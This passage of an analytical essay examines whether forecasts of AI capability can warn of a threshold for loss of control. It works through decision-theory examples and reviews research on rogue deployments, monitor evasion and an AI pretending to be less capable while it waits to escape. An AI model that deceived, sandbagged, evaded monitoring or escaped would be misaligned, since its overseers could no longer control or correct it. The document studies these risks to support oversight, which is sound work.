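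His example also applies to escape. Suppose an AI system copies itself to new computers while security teams hunt for the copies. The outbreak ends if each copy sets up fewer than one new copy on average before someone shuts it down, and it can grow indefinitely if the average is more than one. The threshold is exactly one, and a slightly better model might cross it.

But people could also use the same mathematics to anticipate the threshold. If the average, *k*, is below one, a single escaped copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) copies in total, including itself. That is 2 copies when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Security teams could see outbreaks getting larger and estimate when *k* would reach one. Engineers loading a new reactor use a similar method to find its threshold without crossing it. They add fuel in steps, measure the neutrons after each step, and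 extrapolate to the amount of fuel at which the reaction would sustain itself.

This matters because the single-shot premise does not prove premise 4, though it might seem to. Even without a successful escape to study, people might work out where the threshold is from failed attempts, if those attempts follow a pattern that continues up to the threshold.

Failed escape attempts might not give enough warning, because an AI system may have reason to wait until it can succeed. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's concern with a hypothetical AI system whose IQ is now 200 and doubles every six months. It would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best strategy is to behave well for a year and perhaps pretend to be less intelligent than it is. If systems did this, people would see failed escapes mainly from those that were too weak or too careless to wait. A long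 period without failed escapes could mean that the defences were working or that the systems had become more patient.

Yudkowsky also argues that a familiar kind of improvement can suddenly have new effects. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. An observer who had seen only the first step would have expected little from the second, which produced a species that took over the planet. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so small changes could improve that ability dramatically. AI companies train their systems to be useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

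Christiano's answer persuaded Alexander to put little weight on the comparison with chimpanzees, but it is less reassuring about AI systems' ability to escape than about their usefulness. Christiano accepts that features of a technology can change quickly when nobody is trying to optimise them, and companies don't try to make their systems better at escaping. They do train them to write code, make plans and find security flaws, all of which could help a system escape. These skills may therefore improve smoothly while the ability to combine them against human defenders improves in jumps.

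Premise 4 is too strong if it means that people can learn nothing about the threshold from weaker systems. Failed escape attempts would reveal weak defences and some of the abilities needed to exploit them. But people can't assume that the same pattern will hold for a system that has a better chance of escaping and might hide that fact.

### Chess ratings

Computer chess shows how useful a forecast can be when the threshold is on the same scale. The Elo system rates players by their results against each other. If a computer's rating is *d* points above a grandmaster's, its expected score per game is

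*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A computer rated 382 points below the grandmaster has an expected score of 10%, and one rated 382 points above has an expected score of 90%. The difference, without rounding, is about 763 points. At 50 points a year, a figure that people often give for the progress of chess programs, the computer would need about 15 years to get from one to the other.

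In a popular version of the story, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000, and the same grandmaster would lose 90% by 2010. But a computer that started at 10% and gained 50 points a year would reach only about 66% after ten years. Reaching 90% would take about 76 points a year. The story also ignores draws by treating expected scores as shares of games won. Writers tell it to show that steady progress can lead to a sudden reversal, and the correct figure weakens that lesson somewhat but doesn't refute it.

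A good forecaster could have predicted the change whether it took ten years or fifteen. If the grandmaster was rated 2,500 and the computer was rated 2,118 and gaining 50 points a year, anyone could have calculated that they would be level in less than eight years. The grandmaster's rating is a threshold with a known location, because it is in the same units as the forecast. Suddenness alone therefore doesn't make a forecast useless.

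Gwern noted that ratings in chess and Go measure what people want to know, who would win, but that nobody has a "take-over-the-world-ELO" for AI. Researchers could start building one by having AI systems attack practice networks while security teams defend them. Both sides would win some rounds, so researchers could rate them on one scale. But ratings come from repeated games, and people could not replay a contest for lasting control after an AI system had won it. A rating from practice networks might not predict the result of that contest.

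### The *Titan* submersible

The director's position is more like that of OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. Yudkowsky and Soares tell its story in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page of their book's online supplement. OceanGate built the hull from carbon fibre and fitted it with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, which measure how much a material deforms. When critics warned that the hull would fail, the company answered that it was monitoring the hull and would see the signs.

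According to one account, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told senior managers in January 2018 that the design of the submersible *Titan* was unsafe. He argued that repeated dives could damage the hull, and that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to approve tests with people on board until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. On 15 July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang as *Titan* rose to the surface. The gauges then showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and the next few deep dives went well. On 18 June 2023, the hull imploded and killed everyone on board.

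Yudkowsky and Soares argue that measurements are little help to people without a theory of what they mean. OceanGate had accurate figures for the strain but didn't know which reading meant the hull was about to collapse. A perfect forecast of the strain on the next dive would have given the company the same kind of figure a little earlier.

Yet on their own account, OceanGate could have avoided the disaster without that theory by adopting a rule to stop diving after any unexplained permanent change in the readings. The rule would have grounded *Titan* eleven months before it imploded. The company only needed to know what normal readings looked like and be willing to obey the rule. This rule would not be safe for every hull, since Lochridge was right that one might fail without useful warning. But *Titan*'s readings did change beforehand, and the company lost its chance to prevent the disaster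 because it kept diving without understanding the change.

A similar rule would be harder to apply to AI. Readings from a sound hull should be much the same after every dive, so a permanent change stands out. But AI developers want each new model to differ from the last, and they can't explain much of what any model does. If they stopped at every unexplained change, they would have to stop now. Some people would welcome that, but most developers would look for reasons to treat each change as harmless.

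Engineers could often find a harmless explanation for a warning sign. Yudkowsky and Soares mention laboratory experiments in which researchers induced AI systems to try to kill their operators. They concede that nobody knows how much those systems were acting out a familiar story about AI and how much they were planning. An engineer who dismissed such results as role-play might be right most of the time. A laboratory could choose a narrower rule and stop only if, for example, a model made an unexplained attempt to copy itself. It would then have to decide which signs to include without knowing which ones precede an escape.

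## How much a forecast is worth when the threshold is uncertain

To decide whether her list should change her plans, the director has to weigh the chance that the next model will pass the threshold, and the harm if it does, against the drawbacks of waiting. Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, described a way to do this in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*.

On Howard's account, information has value only if it can change a choice. Its value is the best average result someone can expect if she sees the information before choosing, minus the best she can expect if she chooses without it. A weather forecast that is always right is worth nothing to a man who will carry an umbrella whatever it predicts, and a warning is likewise worth nothing to someone who will do the same thing whatever it says.

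To keep the calculation simple, suppose again that each model's capability is a single number on a 100-point scale. The numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works and are not estimates of any real risk.

### The crossing risk

The director does not know the threshold, so let *F*(*x*) be the probability she gives to its being at or below *x*. Her present model has capability *a* and has not passed the threshold, and the next will have capability *b*. The crossing risk, *r*, is the probability that the next model passes the threshold, given that the present one has not.

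Before she takes the present model into account, she gives probability *F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*) to a threshold between *a* and *b*. The present model rules out every threshold up to *a*, which leaves a total probability of 1 − *F*(*a*). The crossing risk is the share of what remains that lies in the next step:

*r* = (*F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*)) / (1 − *F*(*a*))

Suppose she first thought the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Her present model is at 40 and the next will be at 45. The risk of crossing the threshold is 5/60, or 1/12, which is higher than the 1/20 she would first have given to that range.

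Now say that she gains *G* if she builds the next model and it falls short of the threshold, loses *L* if it passes the threshold, and gets nothing if she doesn't build it. Building gives her an average result of (1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*. This is better than nothing only if

*r* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

A decision-maker can accept up to a 20% risk of crossing the threshold if the loss is four times the gain, but just under 1% if the loss is a hundred times the gain.

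A model past the threshold might never try to escape, so *L* has to be an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose *G* is 1 and the harm from an escape is 1,000. Then *L* would be about 4 if the model had a 0.5% chance of escaping, and about 99 if it had a 10% chance. That chance depends heavily on the model's propensities, which the director's list leaves out. She therefore has to judge those propensities before she can tell how much risk of crossing the threshold to accept.

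### A worked example

The director's present model is at 40, and she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. The next model will be at either 45 or 70, with equal probability. The crossing risk is therefore 1/12 for a model at 45 and 1/2 for a model at 70. *G* is 1.

In the first case, *L* = 4, so she can accept a risk of up to 1/5. Without a forecast, her crossing risk is the average of 1/12 and 1/2, which is 7/24, or about 29%. Building would give her an average of 17/24 − 4 × 7/24 = −11/24, so she doesn't build and gets 0. With a perfect forecast, she would still refuse to build a model at 70, but she would build one at 45, for an average result of 11/12 − 4/12 = 7/12. The forecast will be 45 half of the time, so having it is worth half of 7/12, or 7/24.

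Suppose instead that someone tells her where the threshold is, but not how capable the next model will be. She would build only if the threshold were above 70, because then either model would be safe. If it were between 45 and 70, she would have an even chance of crossing it, which is too high. The threshold is above 70 half of the time, so knowing it is worth 1/2. If she knew both numbers, she would build whenever the next model was below the threshold, and knowing both would be worth 17/24.

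With *L* = 100, the highest risk she can accept is 1/101. Even the small step to 45 has a risk of crossing the threshold more than eight times as high. She would refuse to build after either forecast or without one, so the forecast is worth nothing.

| What the director learns before she decides | Value if *L* = 4 | Value if *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The next model's capability | 7/24 (about 0.29) | 0 |
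| The threshold | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 17/24 (about 0.71) | 17/24 (about 0.71) |

A forecast can therefore give warning at modest stakes even when people don't know where the threshold is. In this example it gives none at high stakes, because no forecast the director could receive would change her decision.

At *L* = 4 she would stop without a forecast, so the forecast helps by letting her build when it is favorable. If *L* were 2, she would build without a forecast, and a forecast of 70 would warn her to stop. The forecast has some value whenever *L* is between 1 and 11, and is most useful when *L* is about 2.4. Below 1 she would build either model, and above 11 she would build neither. Two people can therefore ignore the same perfect forecast for opposite reasons, one because he thinks passing the threshold would do little harm and the other because she thinks it would be ruinous. Yudkowsky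 is like the second person, since he was worried whatever anyone forecast for the next model.

Knowledge of the threshold keeps its value at high stakes because a director who has it never builds a model that passes the threshold, and so never incurs the loss. Adding the forecast then raises the value of her information from 1/2 to 17/24, because she can go ahead when the threshold is between 45 and 70 and the next model is only at 45. The argument is right that at these stakes the forecast is worth nothing unless she knows the threshold.

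She would also need to trust whoever located the threshold. At *L* = 100, she should act on an assurance that the next model falls short of it only if she is more than 99% sure the assurance is correct, so an expert who was right 19 times out of 20 would not be reliable enough.

### Precautions and the cost of waiting

At *L* = 100 the forecast is worth nothing partly because the director has only two options. In practice she could also strengthen the defences. Suppose that precautions would reduce her result by 0.2 and would certainly raise the threshold by 5 points, wherever it is. The threshold was above 40, so it would now be above 45, and a model at 45 could not cross it. If the forecast were 45, she would take the precautions and build, for a result of 0.8. If it were 70, the risk of crossing would still be 5/12, and she would stop. Without a forecast she would have to allow for a model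 at 70, so she would stop too.

The forecast is now worth 0.4, although the stakes are unchanged and she has learned nothing about where the threshold is. She can use it to check whether her precautions are large enough for the next step, but only if she knows how far they raise the threshold, in the same units as the forecast. That may be almost as hard to establish as the threshold itself. Stricter permissions, for example, might delay a capable system a great deal or hardly at all.

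The example also assumes that she loses nothing by waiting. Suppose a less careful laboratory would build a similar model if she didn't, and she would lose 10 as a result. She should then compare building with a loss of 10 instead of 0, and the highest crossing risk she can accept rises from 1/101 to 11/101, or about 11%. With a forecast of 45, which carries a risk of about 8%, she would now go ahead, even though she knows no more about the threshold and her model is no safer. If she has overestimated how reckless her rival is, she will take a risk she should have refused.

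### Six small steps instead of one large one

A developer might hope to make the move from 40 to 70 safer by dividing it into six steps of 5 points. The crossing risk of the first step is 1/12. If the model at 45 turns out to be safe, 55 points of the scale remain in which the threshold could lie, so the next step has a risk of 1/11. The risks of the remaining steps are 1/10, 1/9, 1/8 and 1/7. The chance of getting through all six is

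11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 6/12

The total risk is 1/2, exactly what it was for the single jump.

The same is true for any number of steps and any belief about where the threshold lies. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) analyse a general model in which raising some quantity past an unknown level triggers a catastrophe. Their examples come from climate change and pandemics. If the catastrophe follows at once, the probability of avoiding it is 1 − *F*(*m*), where *m* is the highest level reached and *F*(*m*) is the probability that the threshold is no higher than *m*. This probability does not depend on the number of steps taken to reach *m*, because each safe step rules out the thresholds below it and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

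Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if developers learn or correct something along the way. Suppose tests on a model at 55 would show whether the threshold was above 70. The director would face a risk of 1/4 in getting to 55, and would continue to 70 only if the tests showed it was safe. This would halve the total risk, and she would still reach 70 half the time.

Alternatively, suppose that after each safe step her engineers find and fix weaknesses in the defences, which raises the threshold by 4 points. The first step still covers 5 of the 60 points where the threshold might have been at the start. Each later step also takes the model 5 points further, but because the threshold has risen by 4, it covers only 1 more of the 60. The six steps cover 10 points in total, so the risk is 1/6. A single jump would have carried the same risk if the engineers could have raised the threshold by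 the same 20 points without seeing the models in between. The small steps help because they show the engineers what to fix and give them time to fix it.

Splitting a risky plan into small steps can also make it look acceptable. With *L* = 4 and *G* = 1, each of the six steps has a crossing risk below the limit of 1/5, so the director might approve them one at a time even though she would refuse the whole move at once. This would be reasonable if each step brought a gain of 1, for a total of 6. But if the whole move brings a gain of 1 and each step a sixth of that, the limit for a single step falls to 1/25, which the risk of the first step already exceeds.

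All of this assumes that a developer who passes the threshold finds out immediately. Liski and Salanié mainly study the case where the catastrophe comes after a delay of unknown length, so people may have triggered it without knowing. They call the probability of this the "legacy of the past". Suppose the director takes one step every six months, and a disaster comes on average two years after a model passes the threshold. Six months after the model at 70, there is about a 73% chance that no disaster has happened. This combines a 50% chance that the threshold is above 70 with a 23% chance that one of the models has passed it but the disaster is still to come. So if she has taken six steps and seen no disaster, there is still a 31% chance (23 out of 73) that she has already passed the threshold.

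The formula assumes that a catastrophe, once triggered, always happens eventually and has the same chance of happening each month until it does. If an AI system waited for its best chance to take control, or never tried, this assumption would be wrong, and a period without a catastrophe would be weaker evidence that the threshold was still ahead.

### Hours and doublings

The 100-point scale is invented, but real forecasts also need a scale, and the choice of scale can determine the answer. Suppose the director measures capability by time horizon. Her current model has a horizon of 16 hours, and the next will have a horizon of 32. She thinks the threshold is somewhere between 16 and 2,048 hours but has no idea where in that range.

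She might express this by giving every hour in the range the same probability. The step covers 16 of the 2,032 hours, so the crossing risk is about 0.8%. Or she might give the same probability to each of the seven doublings between 16 and 2,048 hours. The step is one doubling, so the crossing risk is 1/7, or about 14%. With a gain of 1, she would make the same decision either way if *L* were below 6 or above 126. Between those values, including at *L* = 100, she would build under the first calculation and stop under the second.

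Both ways of spreading the probability involve an assumption about where the threshold is. Equal probability for every hour puts about half of the total in the last doubling, from 1,024 to 2,048 hours, and makes the threshold as likely to be above 1,032 hours (about half a year of full-time work) as below. Equal probability for every doubling lowers that midpoint to 181 hours, a little over a month of work. If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, it also makes models equally likely to reach the threshold in every period of the same length. A director who believed she had no opinion about the threshold would still have to choose one of these scales, or a third, and accept its consequences.

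Philosophers know this as a problem for the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides the possibilities. A director with a definite opinion doesn't have this problem, because the scale affects the result only when she uses it as a substitute for reasons. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the threshold is between 16 and 32 hours, it is still 5% when she calls the same range one doubling.

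Better forecasting can't supply those reasons, because they have to come from evidence about what an escape would take. Doublings also don't become a natural unit just because forecasters often use them. Fithian found that some tenfold increases in task length are much easier than others, which is a reason to doubt that equal ratios mark equal amounts of progress.

### Abilities that do not fit on one scale

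Alfour makes a more basic objection in the blog post *There is no IQ for AI*. He argues that many people picture AI progress as a climb up a single scale of intelligence with recognisable danger levels, even if they would deny believing in one. But AI abilities have not arrived in the order people expected: systems could write good essays while they still failed to count the letters in a word. If there is no single scale, "a model at 45" has no clear meaning, and neither does *F*(45).

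Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reach a similar conclusion by philosophical argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. Two people could give a system the same rating on every kind of task and still get very different totals when they add up the ratings, because they could choose different but equally reasonable weights for each kind of task.

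Some evidence suggests, however, that AI abilities are closely linked. A reader who replied to *There is no IQ for AI* quoted a statistical analysis of 1,232 language models in which a single common factor accounted for 85% of the variation in test results. Other readers doubted it because many of the models may have been adapted from the same few originals, which would make their abilities look more closely linked than they are. Even if the figure is right, an escape might depend on abilities that the common factor doesn't capture, and people still wouldn't know at what level of that factor the danger begins. Close links would also have a disadvantage, because the skills needed for an escape would tend to arrive together, leaving people less chance to see one of them cause trouble alone.

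The method survives without a single scale. A comment on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* suggests that arguments about AI systems rapidly improving themselves become only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of abilities instead of one quantity. The director can make the same change. In place of a number, she gives each model a profile, which is simply its list of success rates. Let *H* be the probability she gives to a profile being enough for a lasting escape. The crossing risk is then

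*r* = (*H*(new) − *H*(old)) / (1 − *H*(old))

as long as the new model is no worse at anything and extra ability never makes an escape harder. The rule for when to build stays the same, and so does the value of information. Dividing a move into smaller steps still leaves the total risk unchanged, because it depends only on the final profile and not on the order in which the abilities improve.

When an escape depends on more than one ability, the director can no longer judge the risk from the size of the step. Suppose it depends on deception and long projects, and the present model scores 40 in both. The level required in each is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100, independently of the other. One possible successor scores 100 in deception and 40 in long projects, and another scores 70 in both, so both raise the average score by 30. If an escape needs both abilities, the risk of crossing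 the threshold is zero for the lopsided model and 1/4 for the balanced one. If either ability is enough, the lopsided model is certain to cross and the balanced one has a 3/4 chance of crossing.

A forecast of the average would hide this difference. The director could see it in her list, but she would still need to know whether an escape requires both abilities or only one, and Uuk and colleagues found no validated model she could use to find out.

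## Partial knowledge of the threshold that would make forecasts useful

The director may never learn exactly where the threshold is, but partial knowledge could still make her forecast useful. It would help her to know that the threshold is above one level or below another, that an escape requires one particular ability, or that problems would be visible well before an escape became possible.

### Lower bounds

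A lower bound is a capability below which people know that loss of control is impossible. In the worked example with *L* = 100, the threshold could be anywhere from 40 to 100. The director could accept a crossing risk of at most 1/101, so she refused to build whether the forecast was 45 or 70.

Suppose she learns that the threshold is above 50. A model at 45 can't cross it, so if the forecast is 45 she builds and gains 1. If the forecast is 70, the crossing risk is 20/50 and she stops. The two forecasts are equally likely, so the forecast and the bound are worth 1/2 together, though each is worth nothing alone. With only the bound, she would have to allow for a model at 70, and her average risk of 1/5 would still be about twenty times her limit.

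She doesn't have to be certain of the bound. If it were wrong, the threshold would be somewhere between 40 and 50, and a model at 45 would have an even chance of crossing it. So she could act on the bound if the chance that it was wrong were below 2/101, or about 2%. For a model at 49, just under the bound, that chance would have to be below about 1.1%.

One way to get a lower bound is to argue that a model lacks an ability that any catastrophe of the relevant kind would require. Analysts first show that the ability is necessary, and testers then show that the model doesn't have it, even when they do their best to bring it out.

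METR reached a conclusion of this kind in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It studied the most capable internal models of four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. But according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR did not claim that the agents could take over. The agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to sustain a rogue deployment under a serious investigation.

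A lasting escape would have to survive a serious investigation, so if METR is right, the best models of March 2026 were below the threshold for loss of control.

Either step of such an argument can fail. The model might avoid the investigation, for example by leaving no sign that anything was wrong. Or it might have the ability, but the tests missed it because the model held back or the testers never found the right way to prompt it. A model that can sometimes succeed might also fail every test by chance. If it fails all of 300 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%.

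### Upper bounds

An upper bound is a capability level at which people know that loss of control is possible. Suppose *L* = 4, so the director accepts a crossing risk of up to 1/5. If the forecast is 45, the crossing risk is 1/12, and she plans to build. She then learns that the threshold is at most 60. It must now lie between 40 and 60, a range of 20 points instead of 60. The step from 40 to 45 covers 5 of those 20 points, so the crossing risk is 1/4 and she decides not to build. Building would have given her an average result of 3/4 − 4 × 1/4 = −1/4. Any upper bound below 65 would have changed her decision.

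The effect of each kind of bound follows from the formula for the crossing risk. As before, *a* is the present model's capability, *b* is the next model's, and *F* describes her beliefs about the threshold. If she learns that the threshold is above some level *l* between *a* and *b*, her risk becomes

*r* = (*F*(*b*) − *F*(*l*)) / (1 − *F*(*l*))

and if she learns that it is at most some level *u* above *b*, her risk becomes

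*r* = (*F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*)) / (*F*(*u*) − *F*(*a*))

Learning a lower bound on the threshold never raises a decision-maker's estimate of the risk, and learning an upper bound never lowers it. A lower bound can therefore change her decision only from "stop" to "proceed", and an upper bound only from "proceed" to "stop".

People who disagree about AI risk may therefore offer each other the wrong evidence. If a developer shows that its model can't do something dangerous, a listener who was already confident enough to go ahead has no reason to change course. A researcher's demonstration of a frightening ability also gives no reason to change course to someone who already wanted to stop.

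Upper bounds are easy to find if they can be very high. Almost everyone would agree that a system better than all of humanity at every task could escape, but the director's next model is far less capable than that. A useful upper bound would have to be close to the capability of the models that people are about to build. Researchers might find one by having a model, or a team of human experts standing in for one, try to hide and spread in a realistic copy of the internet while security teams hunted for it.

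If the attackers won, though, they would have beaten the defenders only in the exercise and only for as long as it lasted. No test can show that a system would stay free for good. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that people can fully observe loss of control only once they can no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down. The only direct proof of an upper bound on the threshold might therefore be the disaster itself, and a confident developer could still dispute any weaker evidence.

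### A necessary precursor

The director could also get a lower bound from a single ability. Suppose a model can't escape without reaching a certain level at long projects. Any model below that level is then below the threshold, and she can check this from one line of her list without knowing how the other abilities combine.

If she knew that a model needed a score above 40 in long projects to escape, she could safely build the lopsided model described earlier, however good it was at deception.

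If a model lacks a precursor ability, it can't escape, but if it has the ability, the director knows only that this one obstacle is gone. A precursor is therefore most useful if models acquire it late. Huang and colleagues tested 13 leading models for situational awareness, which includes recognising that someone is monitoring them, and the average score was 0.71 out of 1. Even if escape requires situational awareness, the director can no longer rule out escape by most leading models on the grounds that they lack it.

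Analysts may also be wrong that an ability is necessary. Many accounts of escape begin with an AI system copying its weights out of the developer's network, so a developer might feel safe with a model that can't do this. But Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signals in the Noise* that weight theft is becoming a less central concern. Developers increasingly improve results by letting models compute for longer on a task, so what an agent can do with paid online access to a model matters more. A rogue agent with such access might not need to copy the weights, because the provider's computers would run the model for it.

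Bollinger and colleagues suggest watching for a different requirement, which is that an agent as capable as the leading models needs somewhere to run. At present, each step of such an agent's reasoning passes through one of a few cloud companies, and Bollinger and colleagues consider these companies the most reliable place to detect it. Detection there would become less reliable if people could run equally capable models on their own machines.

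A system can also get a missing ability from people or other systems. A model that can't pass an identity check might pay someone to pass it, and one that is weak at long projects might hand parts of the work to another model. To establish that an ability is a precursor, analysts would need to show that a system can't get it from others.

### Reaction margins

A reaction margin is the distance between the point where trouble becomes visible and the threshold. Suppose the director knows that models always show obvious signs of trouble at least 10 points before they can escape. Her current model, at 40, shows none, so the threshold must be above 50. This is the same lower bound as before, so she can build a model at 45.

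If the model at 45 also shows no trouble, the threshold must be above 55, and she can go on to 50. She can continue in steps of 5 until a model shows trouble. Because the model before it showed none, she is then still more than 5 points short of the threshold. A jump from 40 to 70 could take her past both the first signs of trouble and the threshold. Small steps reduce the total risk only when there is a margin, because the margin lets her stop in time. She can use the forecast to check that each step is smaller than the margin.

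A *Q&A* (2026) about AI research at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, gives some reason to expect a margin. It argues that loss of control would probably not happen overnight, and borrows Hemingway's line that people go bankrupt "gradually, and then suddenly". IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes that governments watch for the danger using indications and warning, an intelligence method in which analysts decide beforehand which events would suggest that a threat was growing. But the director can't infer from a gradual start how long the gradual stage will last.

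METR's findings suggest what a margin might look like. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, stresses that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment but could not have sustained one. If models can start a rogue deployment well before they can sustain one, people have time to respond. But a rogue deployment runs without human knowledge, so much of that time might pass before anyone noticed it.

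Outsiders would find loss of control especially hard to notice. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI, and identified 12 kinds of trace that a system outside human control might leave in public or semi-public sources. Two of the most useful were signs of an agent doing far more than a task required and of an agent applying very advanced skills to trivial goals. They concluded that investigators could not use open sources alone to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that the opportunity to detect it may be shrinking. As of June 2026, they had no confirmed case to test their methods on.

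People must also respond once they notice warning signs. Gruetzemacher (*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026) points out that very little research covers what to do after a system begins to operate outside human control. He recommends automatic cut-offs for accidents and gradually stronger measures against systems that resist, but neither will help if people ignore the signs. OceanGate had more than five years to act between David Lochridge's warning and the loss of *Titan*. According to *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, industry experts wrote to the company with similar fears two months after he spoke up.

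### EleutherAI's model of two labour pools

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* tries to calculate whether people would see trouble in time. Its main author, David Johnston, divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct later systems. Uncooperative labour makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to behave in the same way. Johnston classifies each task a model completes rather than the model as a whole, so a single model can contribute to both pools.

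People and cooperative AI systems produce some uncooperative labour by accident, which Johnston calls leakage. Uncooperative labour also reproduces itself and finds ways to avoid detection. On the other side, people and cooperative systems build tools to detect misbehaviour and fix it. If *q* is the uncooperative share of AI labour, and *p* is the uncooperative share of newly produced labour, then

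*q*′ = *γ*(*p* − *q*)

where *q*′ is the rate at which *q* changes and *γ* sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. The share rises when new labour is less cooperative than existing labour, and settles when the two are equal. Johnston measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in months, so the path is the same whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

Johnston starts *q* at 5%, because developers' own monitoring suggests that models misbehave in roughly 2.5% of cases and he assumes it catches about half of the misbehaviour. He sets leakage at 6.2% and assumes that both kinds of labour are equally good at reproducing themselves. With these values, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%, well above the 10% he treats as high risk.

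In the equations, the uncooperative share of AI labour stops at 25% because a round that starts with that share produces a next round with the same share. Of every 100 units, 75 are cooperative and 25 uncooperative. The 75 produce about 4.7 uncooperative units for the next round and the 25 produce another 25, for a total of 29.7. Developers catch and fix about 19% of these, which leaves 24. Some of the fixes also destroy useful work, so total output is 96 units instead of 100, and 24 out of 96 is again 25%.

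Modest changes in the assumptions lead to very different results. The share would stay below 10% if leakage were half as high, or if developers did three times as much monitoring. If uncooperative labour were slightly better at reproducing itself, it would take over completely.

Johnston hopes that a better model of this kind could become part of a warning system. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a simplified guide to the model, presents this as an instrument that could guide regulators. Johnston imagines three zones. In the green zone, the risk of a takeover is low and people can trust their measurements. In the orange zone, both are still true, but the margin has shrunk and people must act to get back to green. In the red zone, the risk is too high or the measurements have started to fail. The orange zone has to be wide enough for people to see that they have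 left green and respond before they reach red. The scheme would not reliably warn anyone who started in red, because uncooperative systems might already be corrupting the measurements.

Johnston ran the model many times with different plausible values to find out how much warning people would get. In 35% of these runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10%. He then checked each run at parity, his term for the point where AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. Of the runs where observed misbehaviour at parity was no higher than it is today, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the runs where it was higher. When AI contributed five times as much as people, the figures were 79% and 22%.

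Observed misbehaviour is therefore useful evidence, but it can't prove that things are going well. For every good run, Johnston found a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. Sudden failures were easier to see than gradual ones, because uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding. If monitors catch a tenth of misbehaviour and the true rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the observed rate jumps from 0.5% to 5%. If the true rate rose slowly, the systems could get better at hiding, and the observed rate might barely change.

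The time available to respond varies widely. In runs where the uncooperative share ended above 20%, it typically passed 20% about 1.4 years after parity, but in the fastest tenth of these runs it passed 20% at around parity. Johnston put parity about a year away because he estimated that AI currently speeds up developers by 20%. METR estimated in November that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which would put that company near parity already.

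Johnston gives the model's predictions little weight because several important values rest on weak evidence, and he does not claim to have built a warning system. He also treats all misbehaviour as spreading to later systems, which is mostly untrue today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. When he let leakage and reproduction vary sharply over time, the proportion of good runs fell from 35% to as low as 20%.

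The model also contains no threshold for escape. The 10% line is a somewhat arbitrary marker of high risk, and Johnston considers the model unreliable once the uncooperative share is large. The model could help people estimate how early they would see trouble, but they would still have to judge how much trouble comes before an escape.

### A score for motive, capability and evasion

Huang and colleagues instead test existing models and give each one a single score. The score is the product of three numbers, which measure the model's tendency to pursue goals that people didn't intend, its ability to cause serious harm, and its ability to avoid monitoring. A model that scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would have an overall score of 0.12. If any of the three were zero, the overall score would be zero, so the formula treats each as a necessary precursor.

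They calculated the scores from 29 sets of tests and compared them with how the same 13 models behaved in 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective without being caught by another AI model checking its actions. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 for each model's average and 0.57 for individual scenarios.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The first correlation is based on only 13 models, five of them from the same family, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario from the same tendencies and abilities they used to calculate the scores, so the scores probably predict failures better in those scenarios than elsewhere. They acknowledge that simulations can't confirm how well the score predicts real loss of control.

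The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, which Huang and colleagues judge to be below a level that might make loss of control possible. But no experiment has established what that level is. Even with a perfect forecast of the next model's score, the director would not know whether the model would reach that level, and a forecast of its capability has the same problem.

The score could still help her in another way. Models with similar capabilities failed at quite different rates, partly because some were much more inclined to act against monitoring. This matters for *L*, which fell from about 99 to about 4 in the earlier calculation when the chance of an escape fell from 10% to 0.5%. If the director could reliably establish through testing that her model had the lower chance, her worthless forecast would become useful, even if she learned nothing new about the threshold.

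Johnston follows AI development over time using rough estimates of its most important quantities, while Huang and colleagues measure their quantities directly but only for existing models. Their results also suggest what people could do with a reaction margin. When they retrained one model against its worst tendencies and warned the monitor about the tricks it was most likely to use, its failure rate fell from 32% to 22%. That improvement would not be enough on its own for a model that could escape.

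### Unauthorised actions in mid-2026

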